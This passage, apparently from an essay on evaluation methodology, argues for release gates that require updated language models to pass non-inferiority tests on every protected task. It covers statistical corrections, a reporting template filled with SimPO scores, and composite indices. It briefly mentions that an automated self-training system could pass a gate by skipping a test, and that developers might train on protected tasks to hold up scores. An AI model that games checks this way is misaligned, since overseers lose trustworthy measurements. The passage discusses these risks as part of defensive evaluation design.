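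Trying many methods requires a correction, unlike requiring one method to pass on every task. If nine methods are all just beyond the margin and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 37% of the time. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, uncorrected testing released one in 97.5% of trials. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on clinical trials with several endpoints, which likewise distinguishes succeeding on all the endpoints from picking one success.

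Their procedure avoids most of this problem by separating the search from the final test:

1. Keep the current model, and fix the tasks, margins and error rate in advance.
2. Compare candidates on development questions and choose one.
3. Run that candidate and the current model on the same fresh questions.
4. Release the candidate if it passes the non-inferiority test on every task, and otherwise keep the current model.
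5. Record the result, including failures.

A repaired candidate should be tested on new questions, or under a plan for repeated testing made in advance. Each release should also be compared with a fixed older model, because small losses can add up over several releases. Five updates that each lose 2 points would all pass a gate that allows a 2-point drop, but together they would leave the model 10 points worse.

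Some automated systems already use gates. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that trains a small model on problems the model itself proposes. The system releases a new version only if accuracy falls by no more than 5 points on the held-out tests of every earlier release, and it counts any skipped check as failed. That last rule is worth copying, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to leave out a test.

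*TAME* (2026) measured how extra caution affects the gains from a loop that repeatedly edits a prompt to improve a model's results. With no allowance for noise, 7 of 10 runs at some point used a prompt more than 2 points worse than an earlier one. Requiring each edit to clear the test by an extra standard error prevented this in all ten runs, and the final gain was about the same, 3.4 points instead of 3.7. Requiring two standard errors lowered the gain by about 2 points, and two runs accepted no edits at all. These were small tests of prompt edits, but they suggest that moderate caution can prevent such drops with little loss in the final gain.

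### A one-page report

Singh proposes a five-line standard for claims that a compressed model matches its original: declare a margin, run a paired equivalence test, report how many answers flipped between right and wrong beside the net change, compare the number of questions with the number the margin requires, and release the individual answers. He illustrates it with two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K questions. The usual report would give a difference of 0.58 points. Using the same run, the fuller report adds that 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right, and that a 2-point margin would have required 2,730 questions.

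A comparison of alignment methods needs a few more lines because it covers several tasks and a training target. The template below is filled in with the published scores for SimPO on Llama-3-Base.

| Line | SimPO on Llama-3-Base |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3 8B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat |
| Training settings and number of runs | Learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁷, one pass over UltraFeedback; one set of scores |
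| Target, with judge | Chat win rate 6.2% to 22.0%, judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
| Protected tasks and margins, set in advance | None declared |
| Every change, in points | MMLU −0.88, ARC +5.04, HellaSwag +1.72, TruthfulQA +14.13, Winograd +1.42, GSM8K −14.78 |
| Mean change | +1.11 |
| Worst drop, with an interval widened for six tasks | GSM8K −14.78 (−19.7 to −9.8) |
| Lowest share retained | 68% (GSM8K) |
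| Mean of the worst two | −7.83 |
| Flips on the worst task | Right to wrong: between 14.8% and 46.3% of questions |
| Questions run and needed | 1,319 run; about 2,300 needed for a 2-point margin if 15% of answers flip |
| Prompt and scorer | Five worked examples on GSM8K; chat format suspected as a cause of the drop |
| Side effects outside the suite | No social or safety behaviours among the six tasks |
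| Decision | Fails at any margin below 14.78 points |

The report still includes the mean, next to the numbers it can hide. The line on flips is worth filling in because losses without gains are much stronger evidence of damage than losses mixed with gains. In Yuan's eight training runs, the extraction task had 22 losses and 15 gains, while the JSON task had 45 losses and no gains. The line on the scorer matters just as much, because changing only how the software picked out the final answer moved one model's GSM8K score in Singh's tests from 23.2% to 56.6%.

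For compressed models, Singh estimates that testing for a 2-point margin on GSM8K requires 1,184 questions at the median flip rate and 3,068 at the upper quartile. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, which is just enough in the typical case but far too few when a method changes many answers.

### Current practice

Published reports fall well short of this template. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit had a margin set in advance. The MMLU stopping rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does act as a gate, but it checks only one average.

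Most of the detail in a composite index's design is in its weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of a widely used index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. A test of office automation counts for 5%, so a 40-point fall on it would lower the index by 2 points.

In some of those tests, though, a success can't make up for a serious failure. In the office automation test, a task scores zero if the model breaks any guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. In one of the coding tests, failing any blocking check also scores zero. Artificial Analysis applies these gates to single tasks but uses a weighted average to score the model as a whole, and that average can combine very different scores. Raschka, who publishes profiles of models by category,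 lists Mistral Large 4 with an overall score of 26.0, averaged from 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

### Objections to gates

Buyers often say they need one number, and sometimes they do. A company comparing models from different developers has no starting model to subtract, so it can't calculate a worst drop. An index weighted by the company's own use is a sensible choice, perhaps with a minimum score for each ability it depends on. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* partly does this, with separate indices for professions such as law and finance, weighted by how often each capability appears in real tasks. When there is a starting model, a buyer can still have one number by applying the gate first and then ranking the methods that pass.

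The complaint that gates block worthwhile trades is harder to dismiss. Losing 3 points of school mathematics may be acceptable if the model stops helping people build weapons. Teams can address this by protecting only the abilities that users need and setting wide margins where a loss would do little harm. If a team still wants to release a method that fails a gate, it can record the exception and the reason, which is better than hiding the loss in an average. A failure can also be a reason to retrain more gently, as the SimPO run at half the learning rate showed.

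Gates based on small tests will also reject good models. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and their gate used 35 to 37 test images per digit and a 3-point margin. Further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy by about a point, but the gate rejected every candidate because the test was too small. I think rejecting good models is acceptable when the risk is serious, but wasteful when it is minor.

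Margins are partly arbitrary, as are equal weights, but a margin is easy to translate into consequences. For a tutoring service that answers 10,000 questions a day, a 2-point drop means 200 more wrong answers. The main danger is choosing the margin after seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that call software tools, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, and all five of its comparisons passed. The paper labels that analysis exploratory and says nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference is negligible. Reporting the decision over a range of margins, as with SLiC-HF above, is a good safeguard when no single margin is clearly right.

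Developers may also train on whatever tasks the gate protects, which would keep scores up even if the abilities declined. The held-out benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used partly guard against this, but they test only the alignment target. Protected abilities also need hidden questions, with new ones after each failed attempt. Artificial Analysis runs its office automation test on 657 private tasks, so hidden questions are practical even for a public leaderboard.
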